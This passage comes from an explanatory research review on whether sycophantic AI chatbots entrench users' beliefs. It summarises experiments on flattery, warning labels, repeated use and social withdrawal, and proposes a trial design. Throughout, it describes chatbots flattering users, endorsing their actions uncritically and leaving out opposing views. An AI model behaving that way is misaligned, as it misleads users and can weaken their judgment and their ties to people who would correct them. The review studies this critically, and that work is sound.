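The effect also appeared in people's messages, where 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsing one. Neither warmth nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to either rating. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they may have influenced people partly through what they left out, like the one-sided facts about gun control.

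These effects are much larger than the ones on political attitudes, but the comparison is different. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the comparison model in the imagined dilemmas to be critical of the user but polite. Suppose that, without a chatbot, a man who missed his sister's birthday would have rated himself 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If the critical chatbot lowers his rating to 4 and the endorsing one has no effect, the gap is one point. The gap is the same if the endorsing chatbot raises his rating to 6 and the critical one has no effect, but only then has a chatbot hardened his belief.

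Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had looked into neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Someone who has just described a quarrel may take the absence of criticism as support, so a chatbot could reinforce a belief without openly agreeing with it.

The live chats are the best evidence for reinforcement, even though their effects were the smallest. People in these chats discussed their own conflicts and already had opinions about them, whereas people who imagined a dilemma had read about it only minutes earlier, so the replies were helping them form an opinion. The endorsing chatbot in the live chats was also typical in its sycophancy, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. But nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have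 been correct.

### Does a warning help?

If agreeable chatbots do affect people's judgment, warning users about the flattery might help. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who suspected flattery were much less likely to become convinced of something false. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with GPT-4o.

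The researchers told the chatbot in every group to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and varied only the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

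The two warnings about agreement reduced trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on how much people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the conflict. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

The paper's title makes the contrast between perception and influence sound sharper than it is. The longest warning lowered people's sense of being right by 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant but was close to the 0.11 drop it caused in perceived objectivity. The confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The warnings may therefore have helped a little.

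The warning is unlikely to have helped much. Cheng and colleagues' figures for their live chats imply a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between the endorsing chatbot and the critical one. Even the most optimistic estimate of the warning's effect is a third of that gap.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, since people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Participants who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and validated. Another possible reason is that a banner doesn't show what the chatbot has left out. For example, a man who reads that the chatbot may be flattering him still doesn't know how his sister would describe the birthday he missed.

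### A flattering chatbot that moderated people's choices

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants could earn or lose real money on most of the decisions.

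For each decision, participants read the instructions and said which way they were leaning. Then they either made their final choice immediately or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The default chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, had a short prompt asking for friendly, concise replies. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

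Even the default chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The default chatbot's replies were also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

To test whether the chatbots pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. Without a chat, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with each side moving about 0.11 toward the other. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which was not significantly different from no chat (p = 0.34).

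The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard. It widened by a borderline significant amount in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

The figure of 0.22 may exaggerate the effect. Three of the tasks had only two options, so people who changed their minds at random would also have brought the two sides closer together. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' ratings of how likely each option was to be the better one, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations. The two sides still moved closer together, whereas 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive them further apart.

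One conversation about the $1,000 shows how a flattering chatbot could moderate a user's view. A participant who was leaning toward savings told the default chatbot that a 15% fall in the stock fund would be upsetting. The chatbot agreed that peace of mind was worth a lot, but suggested putting a small portion, perhaps a fifth, in the fund anyway. The participant invested $200.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the default chatbot made choices more moderate because it gave people useful information along with the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and they found no sign that this came simply from extra time to think. The two sides also moved closer together when the chatbot raised more points against the participant's leaning. The balance of arguments predicted the effect best, followed by how much the chatbot agreed, and then flattery.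 Two very different experiments suggest that what a chatbot includes and leaves out matters more than how warmly it agrees.

The moderating effect may extend to other models. The researchers sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about two thirds were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment. This comparison covers only first replies, and a chatbot may become more or less agreeable as a conversation goes on.

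### Why the results differ

The experiments appear to contradict each other mainly because they compared different things. The table shows whether people moved further toward the side they already favoured.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to validate (Rathje and colleagues) | Chat about pets | Gun control | Extremity rose by 2.68 points |
| Default (Rathje and colleagues) | Chat about pets | Gun control | No significant rise in extremity |
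| Told to endorse (Cheng and colleagues) | Critical chatbot | Participant's own conflict | Sense of being right was 1.03 points higher out of 7 |
| Told to build confidence (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No chat | 30 decisions | No significant change |
| Default (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No chat | 30 decisions | Opposing sides moved 0.22 standard deviations closer |

The comparison with a critical chatbot shows that the position a chatbot takes can affect people's judgment, but not whether they would have been better off without a chatbot. Agreement alone may not explain the gap, because in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than users of a neutral one.

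The difference between chatbots told to agree and default chatbots explains more. On both gun control and the 30 decisions, the chatbot told to agree left people closer to their original side than the default chatbot did. Agreement seems to have pushed people in the same direction both times, but the default chatbots had different effects. On gun control, the default chatbot left people roughly where they were, and agreement made them more extreme. In the 30 decisions, the default chatbot moderated people's choices, and agreement only cancelled that out.

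The starting points may have differed because people had more left to learn about some topics than others. Someone deciding how much of a prize to redistribute has probably never thought about the question, so even a flattering chatbot may raise a point that changes their mind. Someone with a settled view on gun control has probably heard the main arguments on both sides. The default chatbot did have a larger moderating effect on people who had initially misunderstood a task (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for everyone else), but this is only weak evidence for the explanation because the difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.14).

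Money may also have mattered. People lose no money by giving a more extreme answer about gun control, but someone who ignores good advice about a tax bill may lose a bonus. People may therefore listen more carefully to unwelcome points when they have something to gain. The experiments can't separate this explanation from the one about familiarity, because the political topics were familiar and also had no money at stake.

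Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. This makes it less likely that their result applies only to problems a chatbot can solve for people. But the task closest to ordinary politics was about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, and few people build their identity around that. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image.

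That possibility doesn't show that default chatbots harden political beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves interpret the political experiments as showing that standard models had no effect, and the wider spread of opinion in DeliberationBench may not have come from the policy conversations.

The comparison also explains why the studies seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. People can prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than a default chatbot already gives them. Participants preferred an agreeable chatbot to one that challenged or criticised them, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one.

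### More certain without being more extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how certain they were that their final choice was close to the best one for them. Talking to the default chatbot raised this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others.

This added certainty isn't evidence of reinforcement on its own, because many people had moved away from their original leaning by then and were growing surer of a more moderate choice. The researchers found no evidence that the default chatbot made people more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. Some of the added certainty was probably justified, since people who talked to the chatbot made smaller errors.

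The more sycophantic chatbot fits the reinforcement argument better. On average, it left the gap between the two sides about as wide as it would have been without a chat, but it raised people's certainty more than the default chatbot did. It also seems to have reduced their errors less than the default did, although that difference was not always statistically significant. If Conlon and Schwardmann had recorded only people's choices, the more sycophantic chatbot would have appeared to have almost no effect.

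The bookseller's belief hardened in a similar way, but she had held it for weeks, while these participants had formed theirs minutes earlier. Her brother then showed her good evidence for the other side. Nobody did this with the participants, so their extra certainty might have disappeared at the first objection.

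## Do the effects build up over weeks?

Most people in those experiments talked to a chatbot only once. A few extra points of certainty could matter a great deal if each conversation adds to the last, but not if they are gone by the next morning.

### How small effects add up

Suppose each evening's conversation makes the bookseller e points more certain about the cycle lane, and a share r of any added certainty survives until the next evening. After the second conversation she has the new e points plus the re points left over from the first. After n conversations the total is

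e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = e(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total levels off at e ÷ (1 − r), the point at which she loses as much between conversations as each one adds. With e at one point, the totals are:

| Share that survives (r) | After 2 conversations | After 12 | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | Never |

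If each conversation added three points instead of one, every total would triple. But with r at 0.14, she would still be barely more certain after the twelfth conversation than after the first. The total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the effect of one conversation, whatever the size of that effect. So whether the effects build up depends on how much of them lasts from one conversation to the next, and a single session can't measure that, however large its effect.

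The value of 0.14 comes from the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which about a seventh of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained after a median of ten months. It therefore applies to conversations about ten months apart. For someone who talks to a chatbot every other day, r is the share of the effect that remains after two days, which must be much higher. In the 2025 persuasion experiments described earlier, roughly 39% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, 94% would remain after each two-day gap. If each conversation also added one point, the total would level off at about 16 points.

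The loss probably slows over time, because at that rate almost nothing would have remained after ten months. A quick fade followed by a slow one fits both follow-ups better. The total would then grow more slowly in the first few weeks than it would with a steady loss, but it could be higher after a year if every conversation kept adding a full point.

These figures may not apply to agreeable chatbots, because they come from chatbots that argued for an assigned side, often against the participant's own view. Afterwards, participants went back to the friends, newspapers and habits that had supported their old opinion. An agreeable chatbot pushes people the way they already lean, so everyday life may do less to undo its effect. But each new conversation may add less than the last, because the user has already heard the chatbot's reasons.

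People may also hold on to arguments better when they come up with them themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports tentative evidence of this from AI-assisted political debates. Participants who argued for the other side seemed to get better at seeing its perspective. The improvement was delayed, but it seemed to last longer than it did for participants whose chatbot presented the opposing arguments. The sample was small, and 34% of participants dropped out between sessions. If the same is true of arguments for one's own side, a user who explains his theory to an admiring chatbot every night may hold on to his own arguments longer than the chatbot's.

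### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether the effects build up. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, each lasting seven to 20 turns. Each time, they picked a personal topic from a list of 16. The topics involved something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do real harm.

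All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Because the model already tends to agree, the researchers had it revise the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any remaining approval. Any difference between the two groups should therefore come from active agreement.

After each session, participants rated how certain they felt of their perspective. These ratings did not rise. Ratings with the sycophantic chatbot were no higher than with the neutral one, but they were higher than with the challenging one. The table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups on other outcomes.

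| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | 0.03 |
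| Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 | 0.02 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. Their satisfaction with their social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

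The difference in where people would go for advice appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to have grown with each session. An effect with low retention would follow this pattern, since at r = 0.14 the total reaches 98% of its final level by the second conversation. The same pattern would appear if people simply liked the agreeable chatbot more from the start. Of the ratings participants gave after each session, only feeling understood by the chatbot rose over time, and it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot.

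### Did anyone hear the same belief confirmed repeatedly?

The formula describes repeated pushes on one belief. In this trial, someone could talk about sleep on Monday, a friend on Wednesday and a job on Friday, and the chatbot might support each view only once. Some participants may have returned to the same topic, but they didn't have to. The flat ratings therefore suggest that people weren't becoming surer of their views in general, but the ratings can't show what would happen if the bookseller spent all 12 sessions on the cycle lane.

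The comparison with the neutral chatbot may be more informative about e, the effect of a single session, than about r, how much of that effect people retain. If agreement didn't make people more certain in one session, there was nothing to carry over to the next, whatever the value of r. The comparison counts against the idea that agreement reliably makes people surer, at least in conversations about personal problems.

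The same researchers had found something different in a single-session experiment with 391 people. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next. But they were rating the chatbot's support, and people can feel that a chatbot has given them confidence without ending up any surer than they would have been after a neutral conversation.

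Discussing an issue may itself raise confidence, however agreeable the chatbot is. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, one was the default with no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default, but this difference was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

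If neutral conversations also raise certainty, the comparison in the three-week trial would understate the chatbots' effect. The group without a chatbot can't be used to check this, because its members completed only the first and last surveys and gave no session-by-session certainty ratings.

The chatbots also had no memory of earlier sessions. A chatbot with memory could remind the bookseller of last week's reasons and add to them, and it might agree more readily. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes research prompted by the lack of studies of sycophancy in long interactions. The trial's results may therefore underestimate the effect of a chatbot with memory. They may also be out of date, since developers have replaced GPT-4o with newer models, which could be either more or less agreeable.

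### Losing the people who would disagree

Friends who object are one reason r is below 1. Suppose a man's friends keep questioning his faith in a migraine supplement, so that only half of the certainty he has gained from talking to a chatbot survives from one conversation to the next (r = 0.5). If each conversation adds one point of certainty, his total gain would level off at two points. If he stops discussing the supplement with his friends and r rises to 0.9, it would level off at ten, even though each conversation still adds only one point.

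Ibrahim and colleagues propose that an agreeable chatbot gradually changes the relationships that would otherwise limit its influence. If they are right, the shift toward asking the chatbot for advice and the lower satisfaction with social contact would be early signs of a problem that does not yet show up in ratings of certainty.

Another of their experiments makes the first step more plausible. After one conversation about a personal situation, 592 participants imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or family member. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (by 0.26). Someone who feels this way after telling a chatbot about a quarrel may never mention it to the friend who would have told him to apologise.

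But the trial didn't find that people spent less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't report whether participants took fewer problems to their friends, or whether those friends would have disagreed. Friends can be agreeable too, as some of Allan Brooks's were. The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as an exploratory outcome, so that result needs repeating. They also ran a separate study of 1,099 people, in which a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants put more blame on the person they had quarrelled with or consider that person's perspective less.

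Certainty ratings stayed flat over three weeks, but people could take months to lose touch with friends who disagree with them, so the ratings neither rule out this slower route to firmer beliefs nor support it. The evidence supports a small change in how people regard a chatbot and their friends as sources of advice. Whether that change leads people to hear fewer objections, and then to hold firmer beliefs, remains untested.

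A Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found a similar change over five days. It analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. People who used the version with memory or the one without personal information became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those who used the questionnaire version showed no such drop in comfort asking friends or experts.

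All three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and memory made no significant difference. That slightly weakens the concern about the memory reset in the three-week trial, at least for people's feelings about the chatbot. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that five days of questions about relationships would have made people warier of asking friends anyway. They also didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with people.

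Studies that last for weeks are similarly hard to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants socialised slightly less at the end than at the start. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores.

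People chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so some may have used it heavily because they were having a lonely month. There was again no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the overall fall in socialising. Their main outcomes were loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, so the trial can't show whether people who socialised less became firmer in their beliefs.

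### Does repetition change beliefs in other trials?

The closest thing to an example of a belief that changed only after repeated conversations comes from a trial of chatbot friendliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot act more or less eager to form a relationship by adding an adjustable signal, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and completed a final survey a month later.

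After four weeks, the belief that AI is really conscious was 4.93 percentage points stronger among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among people with a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions to extend what they feel about one chatbot to AI in general.

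This is suggestive, but repetition isn't the only explanation. The people in the daily group had been talking to the chatbot until the end of the month, while the others had last used it weeks before the final survey. A single conversation might have had a larger effect at first that faded before the survey. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or many. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, so this was a shift in a belief they mostly rejected rather than the hardening of one they held.

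Other responses in the same trial changed differently over time. Participants' sense of the chatbot as a friend or a tool formed within the first week and then stabilised. Their sadness when conversations ended grew by 1.92 points a week, mainly because it rose in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Growing attachment therefore doesn't reliably indicate that certainty is growing too.

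The effect of each conversation might also change as people get used to a chatbot. In a month-long study of AI help with misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a measure of how often users agreed with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. A measure of their independent thinking in the conversations stayed at about 7%. Users may have been right to agree more often, because the AI improved their judgments during the sessions. But if people also become more willing to accept what a flattering chatbot tells them, e would grow with each session, and the formula would understate the total.

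Unlike the trial of sycophancy, the Talk2AI dataset tracks people's views on a single topic. Carrillo and colleagues gave the model a hidden instruction never to let the user change the subject. But they also told it to point out fallacies, so any trend in people's conviction would mostly reflect repeated challenge and couldn't show how four weeks of agreement would affect the same belief.

### Do people seek out agreement?

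Researchers set a minimum amount of chatbot use in all these trials. In everyday life, people decide how often to talk to a chatbot and what about. Someone who returns more often because they enjoy the agreement would have more conversations, with less time between them for each one's effect to fade.

Some evidence suggests that people do want to return. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot were more eager to keep using it than those who had the critical one. Scientific American reports that participants preferred the flattering models even when the models gave them bad advice. Usefulness doesn't seem to explain the appeal. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants picked the sycophantic chatbot over the other two, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful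 advice.

People may dislike criticism more than they want extra flattery, as the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggested. In the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. The default was already quite agreeable, matching users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on three standard tests.

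Higher ratings also didn't come with longer conversations. Participants exchanged an average of 3.57 messages and replies with the accuracy-first version and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one, and the number did not differ significantly across versions. This is only weak evidence about everyday use, because people may finish a paid task with a chatbot they wouldn't choose to use at home.

Users' first reactions to a chatbot can also be misleading. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants initially rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but only four points more by the twentieth session. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were still more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. If flattery works in the same way, users could tire of it but keep coming back. However, the trial varied only how friendly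 the chatbots were, not how much they agreed with users.

The average preference also may not hold for the people who would return most often. In the survey of delusional ideas described earlier, people with higher scores were more likely to seek validation from an AI for beliefs that others had dismissed. Such a person might raise the same belief every day and hear few objections in between, so even a small effect could build up. None of these trials involved nearly that much use. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged about two and a half hours with the chatbot in total, whereas Brooks spent 300 hours in three weeks, mostly on one idea.

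## What would an experiment that detects entrenchment look like?

Researchers can only find out whether a chatbot has made a belief harder to correct by trying to correct it. Most of the experiments described so far end without doing this. Many are also too short, or assign topics that participants may not care about. A better trial could follow one belief per person for three months, and earlier studies have already tried out most of its parts.

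### Choosing the beliefs

The experiment should test beliefs that participants already hold. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A language model rewrote each answer as a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

Similarly, the bookseller might rate the statement "The new cycle lane has cut trade on my street". The researchers should ask whether the statement matches her view and how much the belief matters to her, and leave out people with only a passing interest. They should take two ratings a week apart and average them, to limit the usual drift of extreme answers toward the middle.

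Fact-checkers can then sort the beliefs by how well the evidence supports them. The trial needs true beliefs as well as false ones, since a chatbot that makes people firmer in their beliefs only when they are right does little harm. All this sorting has to happen before the researchers assign anyone to a group, so that the chatbots can't influence who stays in the trial.

### Four groups for eight weeks

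The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each discuss the belief with a different chatbot (default, neutral or sycophantic). The fourth group writes about the belief in a private journal for the same amount of time.

Comparing the default chatbot with the journal shows how an ordinary chatbot affects a belief. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one isolates the effect of agreement, which a comparison with a critical chatbot can't do.

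Naveed and Fain wrote two versions of the instructions for a sycophantic chatbot. In the stronger version, they told the model to agree with a user's beliefs even if it had doubts, never to contradict the user, and to back down if the user objected. In the milder version, they asked for warm, validating replies with few expressions of doubt. The milder version suits a long trial better because it is safer and probably closer to the chatbots people use.

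The researchers also need to check that the chatbots behave as intended. Ibrahim and colleagues tested theirs before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. An eight-week trial should use the same version of each model throughout, so that a developer's update doesn't change the treatment.

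Participants discuss their belief at least twice a week, for a total of 16 or more conversations. They can ask for help with a letter, talk through a news story or prepare for an argument with a relative. The chatbots remember earlier sessions. Akbulut and colleagues did this by having a model summarise all of a participant's previous conversations at the end of each day, then adding the summary to the chatbot's instructions for the next session.

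People in the journal group may still ask their own chatbot about the belief. The researchers should ask them not to and record whether they do, but still analyze those who do as part of the journal group. Removing them would leave only the people who followed the request, and those people may differ from the others in many ways.

### What to measure before the challenge

Participants rate their belief and certainty every week. At the end of week eight, the researchers measure four outcomes before they present any counter-evidence.

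The own-side shift is the final rating minus the starting rating, with the sign reversed for anyone who started below 50. Averaging this shift across people can hide entrenchment in some of them. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) measured belief in financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100 and counted a belief as entrenched if it moved at least five points further in the direction the person already leaned. This happened to 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task and 27.6% of those who discussed the misconception with a chatbot that was not told to correct it. Yet the two groups' average changes differed by only 2.4 points (p = 0.48).

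If more people in the chatbot group hardened but the average barely changed, others in the group probably softened. A chatbot that only made answers more erratic would also push more people past the five-point threshold. Researchers should therefore also count the people who move five points toward the other side.

The experiment needs a separate question to measure certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about a narrow range around each participant's answer. If the bookseller rates her belief at 80, researchers could ask how certain she is that a fair review of the evidence would lead her to an answer between 75 and 85.

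Calibration compares people's confidence with how often they are right. The researchers ask participants how confident they are in ten checkable claims related to the belief, such as whether sales fell on a particular street after a lane opened. If a participant is 90% confident in each claim but only six are true, her confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

The Brier score measures this error by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Her six correct answers score 0.01 each and her four mistakes score 0.81 each, so her average is 0.33. If she had been 60% confident in each answer, her average would have been 0.24. If a sycophantic chatbot makes people more certain but worsens their Brier scores, at least some of the added certainty is unjustified.

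The remaining outcome is the participant's choice of sources. The researchers show eight headlines, four from each side, and let the participant choose four articles to read. The score is the share of chosen articles that oppose the participant's belief. Reading the articles could change that belief, so participants should receive them only after the trial's last rating.

### The final challenge

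Every group then receives strong evidence against the belief. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot that argued against people's conspiracy theories lowered their average belief rating from 80.5 to 65.9. Ratings fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. A single written message, tailored to the participant's reasons, had about 79% of the conversation's effect.

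A written message suits this trial better than a conversation, because a chatbot in conversation would respond to each new objection and so give more evidence to participants who had learned more objections. The researchers should prepare each message from the participant's original explanation, before they assign the groups, and have a fact-checker approve it. The evidence will vary with the belief but won't depend on the group. The message also has to contain facts, because when Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version.

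Suppose the neutral and sycophantic groups both start at 80 and are still at 80 after eight weeks:

| Group | At the start | After eight weeks | After the evidence | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 80 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 80 | 80 | 76 | −4 |

A before-and-after test would have ended with the second rating and found no effect in either group. After the challenge, the two chatbot groups differ by 16 points. The journal group helps show which chatbot caused the difference. If its ratings fall to 61, the sycophantic chatbot has made beliefs harder to correct. If they fall only to 75, the neutral chatbot has made people more open to evidence, and the sycophantic one has changed little.

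Comparing changes in points can mislead when people's ratings differ just before the challenge. It helps to treat the ratings as probabilities and compare the odds. At 80%, the odds in favour of the belief are 4 to 1, and at 60% they are 1.5 to 1. Someone who moves from 80 to 60 has treated the evidence as about 2.7 times (4 ÷ 1.5) as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The move from 80 to 76 implies a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who starts at 95 and gives the evidence the same weight of 2.7 will fall to 88, a drop of only seven points, despite being exactly as responsive as the person who fell by 20.

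The classic inoculation experiment, which the psychologists McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961, already included a challenge of this kind. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated it with 679 students at Dutch universities. Some read essays that only supported two widely held beliefs, such as the great value of antibiotics. Others read essays that raised objections to those beliefs and refuted them, and a control group read nothing. Between two and seven days later, everyone read the same strong attacks. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 15, were:

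| Essays | Before the attacks | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Objections refuted | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

If the study had ended before the attacks, the supportive essays would have seemed to strengthen the beliefs most. But people who had read them yielded to the attacks about as much as people who had read nothing. Those who had read essays refuting objections gave the lowest ratings at first but resisted the attacks most.

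This is a problem for the simplest version of the reinforcement argument, because one-sided agreement may raise a rating without making the belief harder to correct. A chatbot that also rebuts objections, as ChatGPT did for Allan Brooks, is more like the essays that produced resistance. The researchers should therefore record how often each chatbot raises and rebuts objections, and check whether this predicts how people respond to the challenge.

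Fransen and colleagues studied beliefs that most people share and rarely have to defend, so their results may not apply to cherished political opinions. They also excluded 188 people who rated a belief below 10, but they collected that rating after the essays, which had already affected people's answers. The cutoff may have kept slightly different kinds of people in each group. A new trial can avoid this by basing eligibility only on ratings collected before the first conversation.

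### After the chatbot is gone

An immediate response to the evidence may not last. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after each message from a persuasive chatbot. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 hardly changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reversed the change. Participants in the new trial should therefore rate their belief again at week twelve, four weeks after they last used the study's chatbot.

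A randomly chosen fifth of each group can wait until then for the challenge. At week eight, they read an unrelated message instead, which lets the researchers measure how much ratings drift without counter-evidence. Their later challenge shows whether any added resistance remains after a month without the chatbot. The researchers can't learn this from people challenged at week eight, who have already seen the evidence and had time to think of replies.

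### Separating reinforcement from persuasion

Some participants will hold opposite views on the same question. The researchers can have them all rate one statement, so that someone who thinks cycle lanes harm trade might start at 80 and someone who disagrees at 20. The regression that Conlon and Schwardmann used can then show how a chatbot affected each side:

final rating = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

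LeanUp is 1 for people who started above 50 and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. Chat is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for the journal group. So β₁ is the chatbot's effect on people who initially agreed with the statement, and β₂ is its effect on people who disagreed.

Suppose a chatbot adds five points to the ratings of people who agreed and one point to the ratings of people who disagreed. The average effect, three points, is persuasion, a shared push toward one side. Half the difference between the effects, two points, is how far the chatbot moved each side in its own direction after subtracting that shared push. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot's shared push was close to zero because the two sides moved toward each other by similar amounts.

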